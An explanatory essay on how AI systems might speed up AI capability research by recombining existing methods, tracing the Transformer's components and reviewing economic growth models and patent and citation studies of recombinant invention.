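# How AI systems might speed up AI capability research by recombining existing methods

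## What counts as recombining existing methods?

Recombination means making a new method by joining existing components, without adding a new basic one. A component is a method, result or tool that people can reuse as part of another method. The idea comes from the general study of technology. *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues, 2014) quotes Arthur and Polak, two theorists of technological change, who held that new technologies are put together "from components that previously exist" and then become possible parts of later ones. The incandescent light bulb, for instance, combines electricity, a heated filament, an inert gas and a glass bulb.

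In artificial intelligence, the idea has a further consequence because the systems that research produces can help carry out more research. Language models train on a large share of the published literature, and with the right tools they can write code and run experiments. If they find good combinations of known methods faster than people do, AI could progress faster, and the better systems could then speed up further research. The strength of this argument depends partly on how much AI research is recombination, and therefore on how the word is defined.

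### Tuning, transfer and new components

Tuning and transfer are close to recombination but distinct from it, and *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) contains examples of both. The paper introduced the Transformer, the neural network design behind most current language models, for machine translation. For one language pair, the researchers lowered the dropout rate, the share of a network's units that training switches off at random, from 0.3 to 0.1. This is tuning, because it changed a setting but not the parts or their arrangement. They also applied the design, with little adjustment, to dividing English sentences into grammatical phrases. It scored 92.7 on a standard accuracy measure, compared with 93.3 for the best specialised parser in their comparison. This is transfer, which means using one method more or less unchanged in a new field. Transfer can be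 very valuable, but it isn't recombination because it doesn't join methods together.

A new basic component is a technique that one cannot usefully describe as an arrangement of earlier techniques in its field. This definition depends heavily on the word "usefully", which creates problems discussed below.

Researchers who study patents draw similar distinctions. Kim et al. (2016) sort inventions into new units of technological capability, new combinations of existing units, and refinements of existing combinations. Strumsky and Lobo (2015), in *Identifying the sources of technological novelty in the process of invention*, distinguish four sources of novelty, ranging from refining what exists to creating a capability from nothing.

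Combinations also differ in recombination distance, meaning how dissimilar the joined ideas are. A training trick is closer to another training trick than to a result from biology. Sternlicht and Hope (2025) collected more than 28,000 recombinations from AI papers in *CHIMERA* and divided them into "blends", which fuse several concepts into one approach, and "inspirations", in which an idea from one domain prompts a solution in another, as when the behaviour of bird flocks suggests a way to coordinate drones. Blends fit the definition of recombination directly, but inspirations fit it less well because a flock of birds is not a working part of any method, and someone still has to turn the idea into one.

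### Taking the Transformer apart

In 2014, a typical neural translation system had an encoder that processed the source sentence word by word and compressed it into one vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. A decoder then produced the translation from that vector. Both were recurrent networks, in which each step needs the result of the step before. These systems translated long sentences less well because one vector had to hold the whole sentence.

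The remedy of September 2014 was attention. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, kept a separate vector h_j for every source word. Before producing output word i, their system gives each source word a score, converts the scores into weights α_ij that sum to one, and forms the weighted sum

c_i = Σ_j α_ij h_j.

The decoder therefore gets a new summary of the source sentence for each word it writes. On English-to-French translation, with training sentences of up to 50 words, the score rose from 17.82 to 26.75 BLEU, which measures overlap with human reference translations on a scale from 0 to 100. The network stayed recurrent. *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (Luong, Pham and Manning, 2015) then compared attention over all source words with attention over only a subset at a time.

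Residual connections came from image recognition, in a paper by He, Zhang and colleagues published in December 2015, *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*. A residual connection adds the input of a block of layers to its output, so the block only has to learn the difference between the two. This let the team train networks of up to 152 layers on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and up to 1,000 layers on CIFAR-10, a set of much smaller images. *Layer Normalization* (Ba, Kiros and Hinton, July 2016) introduced a way to rescale the inputs to a layer by their mean and variance within a single training example. This method was itself adapted from batch normalisation, a 2015 technique that takes the mean and variance across many examples. A survey from February 2017, *On the Origin of Deep Learning*, rated layer normalisation as less influential than batch normalisation,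 but four months later the Transformer used it in every layer.

The closest forerunner of the Transformer, *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference* (Parikh, Täckström and colleagues, June 2016), dropped recurrence and used attention with plain feed-forward networks, the simplest kind, in which signals pass straight through. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The basic model matched the best earlier accuracy, 86.3%, with 382,000 parameters (adjustable numbers), while the earlier model had 3.4 million. Adding self-attention, an optional step that lets the words of a sentence attend to each other, raised accuracy to 86.8%. This step was borrowed from other work of that year. Jakob Uszkoreit, one of the paper's four authors, later started the Transformer project by proposing to replace recurrence with self-attention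 in translation.

In May 2017, Gehring, Auli and colleagues built a translation system from an overlapping set of parts in *Convolutional Sequence to Sequence Learning*. It had residual connections, attention in every decoder layer, and position embeddings, vectors that mark each word's place in the sentence. It was based on convolution, an operation that combines each word with its near neighbours.

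The Transformer, published in June 2017, was built mostly from existing methods. Its encoder is a stack of six identical layers, each of which applies self-attention and then a feed-forward network. Each of these two steps has a residual connection followed by layer normalisation. The decoder layers add a further attention step over the encoder's output. As Gundersen (2025) points out in *A History of Large Language Models*, attention existed before the Transformer. So did dropout (2014), the Adam optimiser (2015) and a way of splitting rare words into pieces (2015).

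What they did was to remove both recurrence and convolution from a full translation system and let attention do the work of relating words to each other. They also changed attention itself. In their version each word yields a query, a key and a value, all of them vectors, and the whole computation is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V,

where softmax is the function that converts scores into weights and d_k is the length of a key. The division by √d_k was their addition. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d_k. With d_k = 64 a typical score is then about 8 in size, large enough to push softmax towards a region where it hardly responds to small changes and learning slows. Dividing by 8 brings the scores back to normal size. The other addition was multi-head attention, in which eight smaller attention computations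 run in parallel and the model joins their results. A single head scored 0.9 BLEU below the best setting. The sinusoidal position codes that the team designed turned out to matter little, since learned ones gave 25.7 BLEU against 25.8.

The gain over earlier systems was large. Vaswani and colleagues reached 28.4 BLEU on English-to-German translation. The best previous result in their comparison was 26.36, from several of Gehring's models working together. Their smaller model scored 27.3, compared with 25.16 for a single model of Gehring's, and used roughly a third of the training computation they estimated for that model. The design also allows more parallel computation than recurrent systems, because a recurrent layer processes a sentence one word at a time, while self-attention handles all positions at once. Gehring's convolutional system could already process all positions together in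 training, but it needed a stack of layers to connect distant words, whereas a single self-attention layer connects any two. In Google's announcement, Uszkoreit (2017) called the Transformer a much better fit for modern machine learning hardware.

### A test for a blurry line

Every invention is a recombination if it is described in enough detail. Attention is a weighted average whose weights come from a small neural network, and weighted averages were already well known in 2014. Gwern's *you could have invented transformers* works towards the whole design in small logical steps, each of which looks natural after the previous one, though hindsight helps a good deal. But if everything counts as recombination, the claim that AI progress consists of recombination is empty, and we can't use evidence about it to predict what AI systems will be able to do.

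People also disagree in practice about what counts as recombination. Sternlicht and Hope had two annotators with science doctorates mark up abstracts of AI papers, looking only for combinations that the authors described openly. The annotators' agreement on whether an abstract contained a recombination at all was 0.578, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most of their disagreements were about that question or about which parts were combined, and few were about the type of recombination.

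A workable test for recombination has two conditions. Each part must already have been published as a method that others could use as a whole, which rules out bare arithmetic such as weighted sums. The gain must also come from combining the parts, so that no single part would produce it alone.

The Transformer passes the test, though not perfectly. Nearly all its parts were already available, multi-head attention runs a published operation several times in parallel, and the scaling factor is a small fix. The evidence on the second question is incomplete. "Attention Is All You Need" reports variations in the number of heads, the sizes, the dropout rate and the positional encoding, but none removes the residual connections or the layer normalisation, so the paper does not establish how much the design depends on each. The attention mechanism of 2014 is better classed as a new basic component,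 because translation researchers had no existing method they could simply plug in to do the same job. Someone who preferred to divide methods into smaller units could reasonably object. The test yields a judgement of degree, and any percentage of inventions classed as "recombined" depends on the size of the units chosen.

### Capability research and AI research agents

Capability research aims to make AI systems able to do more, or to do the same at lower cost. The translation papers include work in each of its main branches. Architecture is the layout of the network, including whether it uses recurrence or attention. Data work is the choice of what a model learns from. For example, Bahdanau and colleagues used a selection method to cut 850 million words of parallel text to 348 million. Training methods include the optimiser, the learning rate, techniques such as dropout and, for current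 language models, learning from rewards. Inference-time tools improve a finished model while it is in use. The Transformer, for example, kept several candidate translations open and chose among them at the end. A current language model may search the web, run code or spend longer on a problem.

An AI research agent is a language model with tools that proposes changes, runs experiments and acts on the results over many steps. It might edit a training script, start a run, look at the score, keep or discard the edit and try another. A verifier, which is an automatic test that scores a proposed solution, lets this loop run without a person at every step. In machine translation, one example is BLEU on held-out sentences. It is quick and takes little compute, but it measures overlap with reference translations, so a system can score higher without translating better. Many research questions don't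 have a verifier even that good.

Research also needs experiment compute, which is the computing power spent on testing ideas rather than on training or serving final models. Vaswani's team reported eighteen variations on their smaller model, and one standard training run of that model took twelve hours on eight graphics processors. The paper also says that one author tuned and evaluated "countless model variants", so the team ran more experiments than it reported.

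AI R&D automation means having AI systems take over AI research and development tasks from people, including this sort of testing. Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems improve their successors, which then do the next round of improvement better. Much of AI R&D can be automated before any such loop speeds up. The acceleration factor, which measures the effect, is the current rate of capability progress divided by the rate in a stated earlier period. A factor of 2 means a year's progress at the old rate now takes six months.

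### The claim in three steps

The claim under examination is that AI systems can speed up capability research by recombining known methods. It needs each of the following steps.

1. **Useful combinations remain untried.** *Inventing Modern Invention* (2024) gives the usual reasoning: possible combinations multiply as the stock of technologies grows, so innovation should in principle become easier. But most combinations are worthless, and Youn and colleagues offer the espresso-making toothbrush as an example. The Transformer is awkward evidence for this step. Layer normalisation appeared in July 2016 and the finished design eleven months later, so people did not leave this very valuable combination lying about for long. Less obvious ones may wait longer.

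2. **AI systems can find and test these combinations faster than people.** Finding and testing are separate abilities. Uszkoreit had worked on a model without recurrence a year before the Transformer, and a good proposal still left his colleagues with a long series of trials. An agent that suggests a hundred plausible designs saves little time if each one needs half a day on scarce machines, unless it also chooses better which to run.

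3. **The gains add up to faster capability progress.** Two tricks may cure the same defect, in which case the second adds almost nothing to the first. An improvement to a small model may vanish in a large one. And if good combinations become harder to find as agents use up the easy ones, a burst of discoveries could raise the acceleration factor for a while and then let it fall back.

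## Why might a larger stock of methods speed up discovery?

A larger stock of methods may leave many more combinations to try, because the number of possible combinations grows faster than the number of methods. A hundred methods make 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples and about 1.3 × 10^30 subsets of any size. Two hundred methods make 19,900 pairs, about four times as many. Each additional method doubles the number of subsets, since it can be added to or left out of every existing one. Counting the different orders in which a researcher could connect the methods would raise these numbers further.

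Researchers can try only a tiny fraction of these combinations. At half a day per test, the machine that trained the smaller Transformer would need almost seven years to test every pair of a hundred methods, and about 220 years to test every triple. A larger stock therefore speeds up discovery only if researchers have a way to find the good combinations.

Economists have built several models of this search. Most describe technology in general, so how well they apply to AI research depends on their assumptions about whether the result of one test helps predict the next, what a test costs, and how competitors react to a discovery.

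### When testing becomes the limit

Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, compared innovation to an agricultural research station cross-pollinating existing plants to get better varieties. In his model, researchers spend resources trying to combine pairs of existing ideas, and sometimes get a new idea that they can combine with others. His example was Edison, who tried thousands of materials as the filament for his light bulb.

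*Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay on models of innovation, works through a simple example. It starts with 100 ideas and assumes that 1% of all pairs are useful. Testing the 4,950 pairs gives 49 new ideas. The stock of 149 makes 11,026 pairs, of which 6,076 are new, and these give another 61 ideas. Growth is modest for several rounds and then accelerates sharply, with 1.6 million new pairs to test by round five and 153 million by round six.

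Now suppose that each test costs $1 million. The whole American economy of 2020, at $21 trillion, could have paid for 21 million tests a year. That covers round five easily but falls far short of round six. From then on, the number of possible pairs no longer matters, and a simple product gives the rate of discovery:

discoveries per year = (research budget ÷ cost of one test) × share of tests that succeed.

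This is why Weitzman concluded that growth is ultimately limited by our ability to process potential new ideas into usable form, rather than our ability to generate them. Once processing is the limit, an AI system that only proposes more combinations adds nothing. Either halving the cost of a test or doubling the share of tests that succeed would double the number of discoveries.

The assumption about costs fits AI research well, since most serious ideas need a training run. The fixed success rate is harder to defend. According to the essay, combinations of already complicated ideas may be harder to get working, which can slow or even stop growth. Or AI may make good combinations easier to find, which can make growth accelerate without limit. The worked example also treats every pair as equally promising, regardless of how similar pairs turned out, and leaves out rivalry between researchers.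 It also counts every useful idea the same, which is odd for a field where one good optimiser can replace several older ones.

### How much better is the best find?

In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Jones (2022) gives every combination, or "recipe", a value instead of dividing ideas into useful and useless. For any given purpose, people use only the best recipe they have found so far. The values are independent draws from one fixed probability distribution. Progress therefore depends on how the best of N draws improves as N grows, which in turn depends on the distribution's upper tail, meaning how quickly very high values become rare.

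Take first an exponential distribution with mean m. Each step of m upwards leaves only 37% as many recipes, however far up one already is. The best of N draws averages about

m(ln N + 0.58),

where ln is the natural logarithm. Testing 100 times more combinations adds ln 100, or 4.6, to the term in brackets, so the best find improves by about 4.6m.

A Pareto distribution has a much fatter tail than an exponential one. With an exponent of 2, the share of recipes worth more than x falls as 1/x². If one recipe in a hundred is worth more than 10, then one in ten thousand is worth more than 100. The value of the best recipe found in N tests grows with the square root of N, so running 100 times as many tests makes the best find 10 times as valuable. The table also includes the normal distribution, or bell curve, whose tail is thinner than the exponential one.

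| Combinations tested | Normal: average best, in standard deviations above the mean | Exponential: average best, in multiples of m | Pareto, exponent 2: best relative to 100 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 5.2 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 9.8 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 14.4 | 100 |

New records are equally frequent in all three columns. Jones proves that after N tests, the chance that the next one beats the record is about 1/N on average, whatever the distribution. Going from N tests to 100N therefore produces about 4.6 new records in each column. The columns differ in how much each new record improves on the old one. With an exponential tail, a new record beats the old one by m on average, which gives a total gain of 4.6m. With a Pareto tail of exponent 2, a new record typically multiplies the old one by about 1.65, and 4.6 such steps multiply it by 10.

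So the same hundredfold increase in testing could bring a modest gain or a transformative one. With the exponential tail, each further hundredfold increase brings a smaller percentage gain. Going from 100 tests to 10,000 raises the best value by 89%, and going from 10,000 to a million raises it by 47%. If the number of tests grows by a steady percentage each year, the best value rises by a fixed amount each year, so its growth rate falls towards zero.

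Whether a tail is thin depends partly on the units. Suppose we measure a training trick's value as the logarithm of the factor by which it cuts the computation needed for a given result, and these logarithms follow an exponential distribution with mean 0.5. Running a hundred times more tests adds 2.3 to the best logarithm, which makes the best factor 10 times larger, as in the Pareto case. With a mean of 0.05, the same increase in testing makes the best factor only 1.26 times larger. For AI research, the size of typical gains, expressed as multiples, is therefore more informative than whether the tail is "thin" on an unspecified scale.

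Jones's main result assumes that people can evaluate every subset of their ingredients. With n ingredients, they can make 2^n recipes, and the natural logarithm of 2^n is about 0.69n. Each new ingredient then adds about 0.69m to the best value even with an exponential tail, so steady percentage growth in ingredients produces steady percentage growth in productivity. An earlier model by the economist Samuel Kortum needed a Pareto tail to get such growth. Evaluating all 10^30 subsets of a hundred methods would give a best value of about 70m, compared with 14m from a million tests.

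Jones suggests that people could evaluate even 10^30 recipes, because only the good ones take time to evaluate. The economist George Akerlof is supposed to have remarked that most combinations are like chicken ice cream, and people can dismiss chicken ice cream without making it. Chess grandmasters likewise find strong moves among an enormous number of possible lines of play. The mathematician Henri Poincaré held that useless combinations never came to an inventor's mind.

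Jones's model differs from Weitzman's mainly in whether every recipe needs a costly test. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* explains that if every recipe in Jones's model needed one, progress would slow down, because the testing budget can't grow as fast as the number of recipes. AI research looks closer to Weitzman's case. Experienced researchers reject many ideas at a glance, but a plausible change to a network often fails for reasons nobody foresaw. An AI system that could judge ideas well enough without testing them would move the field some way towards Jones's case.

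There is a little evidence on which tail is right. If the tail is thin, most new ideas are small improvements, so steady economic growth requires an ever larger flow of them. Jones finds that flows of patents and publications have risen a great deal. He takes this as support for thin tails, though he grants that legal changes may have altered what a patent represents. This evidence does not measure the distribution of gains from AI methods.

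Two other assumptions fit AI research poorly. The draws aren't independent, because designs that share most of their parts usually perform alike. A million tests of close relatives may be equivalent to far fewer independent draws, in which case the formula for the best of N overestimates the result. But similarity also lets researchers use one result to predict others, which they couldn't do if the draws were independent. Jones leaves correlated recipes to later work, although he expects his results to hold if the correlation fades quickly. The assumption that only the best recipe counts is also too strict, since a developer can often adopt a better optimiser and cleaner data together.

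Jones's main calculation leaves out competition and assumes that a fixed share of the population does research. He points out a difficulty with adding competition. With a thin tail, the best and second-best recipes end up close together in percentage terms. If profits depended on that gap, the reward for finding a new best recipe would shrink over time. An AI company might face a similar problem if a huge search produced a method only slightly better than its rival's.

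### Predicting which combinations to test

*Finding Needles in Haystacks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2019) explicitly models AI's role in the search. It distinguishes tools that help researchers find relevant knowledge from tools that predict which combinations will be valuable. Its examples of prediction include Atomwise, whose system picks out molecules that might become drugs. The model has a parameter for each of these abilities and another for how easily researchers form teams.

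The number of methods a researcher can reach is the total number of methods raised to an exponent between 0 and 1, called knowledge access. If the exponent is 0.5, a researcher can reach 10 of 100 methods, or 100 of 10,000. As the stock grows, the researcher can reach more methods but a smaller share of the total. Better search tools raise the exponent. A researcher who can reach n methods has 2^n combinations to choose from.

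The "fishing-out/complexity" parameter, written here as s, governs how well researchers turn those possible combinations into discoveries. It covers both how many good combinations nature allows and how hard they are to find. A researcher's output is proportional to

((2^a)^s − 1) / s.

As s approaches zero, this becomes 0.69a, so output is proportional to the number of methods within reach. Agrawal and colleagues compare this case to a local search, in which an inventor starts from something that works and changes one element at a time. A higher s means the researcher can search more of the space.

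Each parameter increases the effect of the other. If a researcher goes from 10 accessible methods to 20, output doubles when s is 0, triples when s is 0.1, and rises ninefold when s is 0.3. On these assumptions, a system that has read most of the literature and is also good at judging combinations would be far more productive than one with only the reading or only the judgement.

The same formula applies to team formation, where the parameter is the probability that a team's organiser has a working relationship with any given researcher. In a field of 50 researchers, a probability of 0.1 gives an average team of about 4.5 people, and 0.2 gives about 8.3. If their methods don't overlap, two people with ten methods each can search the same combinations as one person with twenty. So larger teams produce more per member when s is above zero, but when s is zero, a team of two produces only twice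 as much as one person.

A language model with broad training does some of the work of a team because it combines knowledge that would otherwise be spread across many people. A thousand copies of that model can run a thousand experiments at once, but they start with the same knowledge and may well generate the same ideas. Agrawal and colleagues account for overlap in what team members know and for teams that make the same discovery. With complete overlap, a team of any size has only the knowledge of a single member.

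The long-run results depend heavily on whether s falls towards zero as knowledge accumulates. Agrawal and colleagues assume that it does, because the number of combinations eventually becomes too large for any search technology. Under that assumption, better prediction raises growth for a period but leaves the long-run growth rate unchanged, whereas better access to knowledge raises growth permanently. If s instead stays even slightly above zero, growth eventually accelerates without bound.

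They chose the declining version partly to avoid that outcome, which they say would break any reasonable growth model. They therefore assumed the limit on AI's contribution rather than deriving it from the model. The limit is still plausible. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* calculates that just 266 ideas have about as many combinations as there are atoms in the observable universe. But to be useful, an AI system would only need to stay better than people at picking a few of them, and the model doesn't show when that advantage would run out.

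The 2019 model also leaves out the cost of individual tests. *Superhuman Science* (2023) and *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (2024), by the same three economists, come closer to including it by treating innovation as a search in several stages. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026), these later papers show how AI can rank candidates before costly testing, so that researchers try those with the highest expected return first and spend less time and money on the search.

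Suppose 50 of the 4,950 pairs are good, and a predictor selects 495 pairs that include 25 of the good ones. Finding 25 good pairs by testing at random would take about five times as many tests. But the predictor also discards the other 25 good pairs. This may not matter much if the tail is thin, since the best discarded pair is probably only a little better than the best one kept. With a fat tail, a single discarded pair could be worth more than everything the search found. That risk is greatest if the predictor was trained on past successes and gives low scores to anything unfamiliar.

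An AI research agent would have to do something close to ranking combinations before testing them. The 2019 model has only a smooth relation between possible combinations and discoveries, with no separate draws that could be independent or correlated, so it can't represent an agent that learns from one experiment which others to skip. It does represent duplicated effort, but it leaves out the race between laboratories, in which the timing of a discovery affects its value.

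### Near or distant combinations

More search power doesn't determine what researchers will look for. Teng, an economist at Yale, asks whether recombination sustains progress or crowds out fundamentally new ideas. Bazzichi and colleagues, in a version of their paper dated 31 October 2026, ask the narrower question of whether AI leads companies to combine ideas that are close together or far apart.

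In one model, a company chooses the distance between the ideas it tries to join. Greater distance makes success less likely but more valuable. A successful company earns monopoly profits until the next innovation displaces it. Raising the share of research tasks that AI performs makes every combination easier, and the proportional gain is largest for distant ones. In the baseline simulation, automating half the tasks multiplies the success rate by about 1.6 at a distance of 1 and about 2.7 at a distance of 2.

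At first, that favours bold research. But automation also raises competitors' success rate and lowers their costs, which draws more of them into research, so each innovator expects to lose its monopoly sooner. Distant combinations increase this risk because they give others more to build on. Past some level of automation, the threat of early replacement can outweigh the technical advantage, and companies turn back to nearby combinations.

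The turning point depends heavily on the simulation's settings. In the baseline simulation, the chosen distance peaks when AI performs about 80% of tasks. With larger rewards for distance, more openings for followers and less crowding among researchers, it peaks at about 25%. There is no turning point if distant discoveries give followers no more opportunities than near ones, or if crowding strongly reduces each company's chance of success. Bazzichi and colleagues present these runs as illustrations, not estimates fitted to data, so neither percentage is a forecast.

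Less distant research doesn't necessarily slow progress. In the baseline, the growth rate of knowledge keeps rising with automation because more frequent discoveries make up for their smaller size. In the simulation with the early turning point, the growth rate rises until AI does about 70% of tasks, then falls. Companies may still choose less distant research than would be best for society, because they weigh their own profits and ignore most of what later discoveries will be worth to everyone else. If the amount of research and the level of automation stayed the same, a slightly greater distance would increase welfare as long as a typical discovery raises the stock of knowledge by less than about 172%.

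The economist Joshua Gans arrives at roughly the reverse order in two 2025 papers, *A Quest for AI Knowledge* and *Growth in AI Knowledge*. As Bazzichi and colleagues describe them, Gans treats AI as a technology for interpolation, filling in answers between points that researchers already know. AI of limited or moderate power makes it easier to work inside well-understood areas, so scientists do more incremental research. They turn to more novel questions only when AI becomes powerful enough. That shift can slow growth, because exploration spreads knowledge more thinly and interpolation relies on nearby known points.

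These results conflict less than they seem to, because Gans varies how capable the AI is, while Bazzichi and colleagues vary how many research tasks it performs. Scientists in Gans's account also respond mainly to what AI makes easier, whereas companies in the other model respond to the threat from rivals. *Growth in AI Knowledge* removes that threat by giving each research firm exclusive rights over its own frontier, and *A Quest for AI Knowledge* includes rivalry among scientists only as an extension. Both accounts could be partly right about AI research. Current tools might favour variations on familiar designs, better tools might make ideas further from existing work practical, and competition might then pull companies back towards safer work.

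It is unclear how far the competitive argument applies to AI developers. A company with the leading model loses some of its advantage when a rival releases a better one, so the fear of early replacement is realistic. But this fear pushes the company towards nearby combinations only if rivals can build on what it finds. If it keeps a training method secret, rivals have less to build on, and by this argument the company has less reason to avoid distant ideas. The argument hardly applies to university researchers, because they publish their methods and have no monopoly to protect.

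The model also simplifies testing. Every attempt takes the same amount of research effort, however distant the idea. Success is random, and failed attempts don't make later ones more likely to succeed. In practice, a distant idea may need new data or software before anyone can test it. Bazzichi and colleagues also set the share of automated tasks from outside the model. A discovery raises productivity in the economy but doesn't make the AI better at research, so the model leaves out recursive self-improvement.

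## What do patents and scientific papers show about recombination?

The growth models do not show how often inventors combine existing parts, how often the results succeed, or whether combining distantly related parts is worth the risk. Patents and scientific papers offer evidence on these questions because patents' technology codes and papers' references indicate what was combined. Most of this evidence covers technology or science as a whole and measures success by citations, so it applies to AI research only indirectly.

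### Two centuries of American patents

Examiners at the US Patent Office label each patent with codes for the technologies that make the invention new. Each of the roughly 161,000 codes combines one of 474 broad classes with a detailed subclass. Code 505/160, for example, stands for the use of superconductors above 30 kelvin in measuring or testing. Youn and colleagues studied the patents granted between 1790 and 2010, treating each code as a component and each patent as a set of components.

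Of these patents, 77% carry at least two codes. In the nineteenth century nearly half had only one, but that share has since fallen to about 12%. About six in every ten new patents introduced a combination of codes that no earlier patent had carried, while the other four reused an existing combination, and this ratio hardly changed in almost two hundred years. The number of codes grew about as fast as the number of patents until roughly 1870, then its growth slowed sharply. By the late nineteenth century, the record contained about 150,000 codes. Youn and colleagues conclude that combining existing technologies drives invention almost entirely.

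The 60% figure is not quite the share of patents that join parts in a new way, because a patent with only one code counts as a new "combination" if that code had never been used alone before. The slowdown in new codes may also partly reflect how the Patent Office keeps its records. When it introduces a code, examiners add it to every earlier patent that contains the technology. A technology therefore first appears in the records with its oldest example, even if that example was crude and the technology became useful only decades later.

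A more basic problem is that two codes may describe things an inventor developed together, such as a material and the process that makes it, rather than two separate methods. The codes also don't show whether the parts were already usable on their own or whether the gain came from joining them. The Santa Fe Institute's *The language of invention* (2015), which announced the findings, called most innovations "rephrasings of past techs" in its headline, a stronger claim than the codes can support.

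Patents show that inventors return to combinations that already work, and that they use a few combinations very heavily. Youn and colleagues calculate that with 10,000 codes, a random search would pick the same combination twice only about once in 10,000 attempts. In practice, about 40% of patents reuse a combination.

Patents also tend to combine closely related technologies. About 44% of the patents with several technology codes have all of them in a single class. The share was about half before 1930, fell to about 30% in the decades after the Second World War, and has since returned to about half. Even the patent for the recombinant DNA technique, which Youn and colleagues treat as an undeniable breakthrough, had 20 of its 24 codes in one class.

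### Are unfamiliar combinations worth the risk?

In *Recombinant Uncertainty in Technological Search*, Fleming (2001) examined whether inventors do better with familiar or unfamiliar components. He used 17,264 US patents and measured each invention's usefulness by later citations. According to AcaWiki's summary of the paper, he rated components by how recently and how often earlier patents had used the same classification codes. He rated whole combinations separately.

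New components and new combinations led to inventions that were less useful on average but varied more in usefulness, with more failures and more breakthroughs. Fleming expected familiar components to make the outcome more predictable, but heavy reuse of components eventually made it more variable. According to AcaWiki, this suggests that the best inventions may be very new combinations of familiar, frequently used parts.

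Greater variability is valuable to anyone who can make many attempts and keep only the best. Suppose, for illustration, that the value of familiar combinations follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that of unfamiliar ones a bell curve with mean −0.5 and standard deviation 1.5. An inventor with only one attempt would do better with a familiar combination. With four attempts, unfamiliar combinations are already slightly better. With a hundred, the best familiar combination averages 2.5 and the best unfamiliar one about 3.3. So if AI systems let researchers test many more combinations, it may make sense to try more unfamiliar ones, provided that the tests can reliably identify the best result.

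Arts and Veugelers (2015), in *Technology familiarity, recombinant novelty, and breakthrough invention*, studied 26 years of US biotechnology patents and found that new combinations of familiar components were more useful on average, more likely to be breakthroughs and less likely to fail. This contradicts Fleming's finding that new combinations are less useful on average and more likely to fail. Biotechnology may be a field where recombination works unusually well, and it is unclear which result is the better guide to AI.

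Arts and Veugelers also found that inventors were less likely to put highly familiar components into new combinations, even though such components were most useful there. They call this a familiarity trap. An AI system has no career invested in one way of using a method, but it learns from papers by researchers who do, and it may pick up their habits.

Science shows a related pattern. Uzzi (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, worked with three co-authors on 17.9 million papers from the Web of Science, a large database of journal articles. The papers date from 1950 to 2000, according to Mukherjee, Uzzi and colleagues (2015). The method takes every pair of works in a paper's reference list and notes which journals they came from. It then compares how often each pair of journals appears together with how often it would by chance. To estimate chance, the team shuffled the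 citation links between papers while keeping the number of citations that each paper gave and received. The score is

z = (observed count − expected count) / standard deviation of the expected count.

Positive scores indicate conventional pairings, and negative scores indicate unusual ones. In 1980, the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* scored 21.55 with *Experientia* and −17.67 with *Life Sciences*.

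Each paper then received two scores, a median z that describes the bulk of its references and a 10th-percentile z that describes its more unusual pairings. Most science was highly conventional. In the 1990s, half of all papers had a median z above 99.5 and fewer than 3% had one below zero, though about 41% had a 10th-percentile z below zero.

The team defined a "hit" as a paper in the top 5% by citations in its first eight years, so the average hit rate is 5 per 100 papers. The table gives the rates for papers published from 1990 to 2000.

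| Bulk of the references | With unusual pairings: hits per 100 papers | Without unusual pairings: hits per 100 papers |
|---|---|---|
| More conventional half of papers | 9.11 | 5.82 |
| Less conventional half of papers | 5.33 | 2.05 |

The most successful papers combined a very conventional core with a few unusual pairings. Among papers with a conventional core, those with unusual pairings were hits 57% more often. The hit rate peaked between the 85th and 95th percentiles of conventionality. Similar results appeared in other decades and in separate analyses of 243 fields.

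None of this proves that unusual pairings cause success, because better researchers might both read more widely and write better papers. Authors also choose references partly to persuade, so a paper with conventional references may draw on unusual sources it doesn't cite. Uzzi gives the example of Newton, who used his new calculus to develop his laws of gravitation but presented them in accepted geometry.

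Journals are also a rough proxy for methods. Attention, residual connections and layer normalisation all came from machine learning papers, so a score based on where papers appeared would probably rate their combination as ordinary. An unusual pairing of journals may only mean that a paper crosses disciplines. *Can Recombination Displace Dominant Scientific Ideas?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) describes a 2020 study of 230,000 physics papers by Fontana and colleagues. Two popular measures of novelty, including Uzzi's, tracked interdisciplinarity more closely than they tracked recognised breakthroughs such as Nobel Prize-winning papers.

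### Complex designs need simpler ones first

It is hard to tell from counts of finished inventions whether the order of discovery matters. Arthur and Polak (2004) studied this question in *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model* by simulating the invention of logic circuits, which turn input bits into output bits. The simulation usually starts with a single NAND gate, whose output is 0 only when both inputs are 1. At each step, the program randomly wires together between 2 and 12 existing circuits and compares the result with a list of useful functions, such as adding or comparing numbers.

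If the new circuit comes closer to one of these functions than any earlier circuit, or does the same job more efficiently, the program keeps it as a component for later circuits. It can therefore keep a circuit that is only partly correct. For example, TECH-712 computed two of the three output bits needed to add a pair of two-bit numbers, and a later circuit added the wiring to correct the third.

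Within 250,000 steps, the standard version of the program produced circuits that could add four-bit numbers. A version with a short list of goals relevant to addition produced an eight-bit adder within 64,000 steps. There are more than 10^177,554 possible functions with the same number of inputs and outputs as an eight-bit adder, so a random search would have almost no chance of finding it. The program succeeded because it first found simpler circuits and then used them as parts. It progressed in bursts. For example, soon after it found a circuit for "or", it found versions with three, four and five inputs.

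The intermediate goals were essential. A full adder, which adds two bits and a carried bit, is a natural part of any larger adder. When Arthur and Polak removed it from the list of goals, the program failed to find even a two-bit adder in a million steps, because no goal led it to keep the half-finished parts. The choice of goals also affected how quickly the search reached a particular design. With a long and varied list, some runs needed over 675,000 steps to reach a four-bit adder, although they built a more varied stock of circuits.

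Attention and residual connections had each been useful in earlier systems, so researchers had kept both, and they were available for the Transformer in 2017. An AI system that recombines methods may need tests that reward partial progress, since a verifier that scores only the final goal could lead it to discard parts it will need later.

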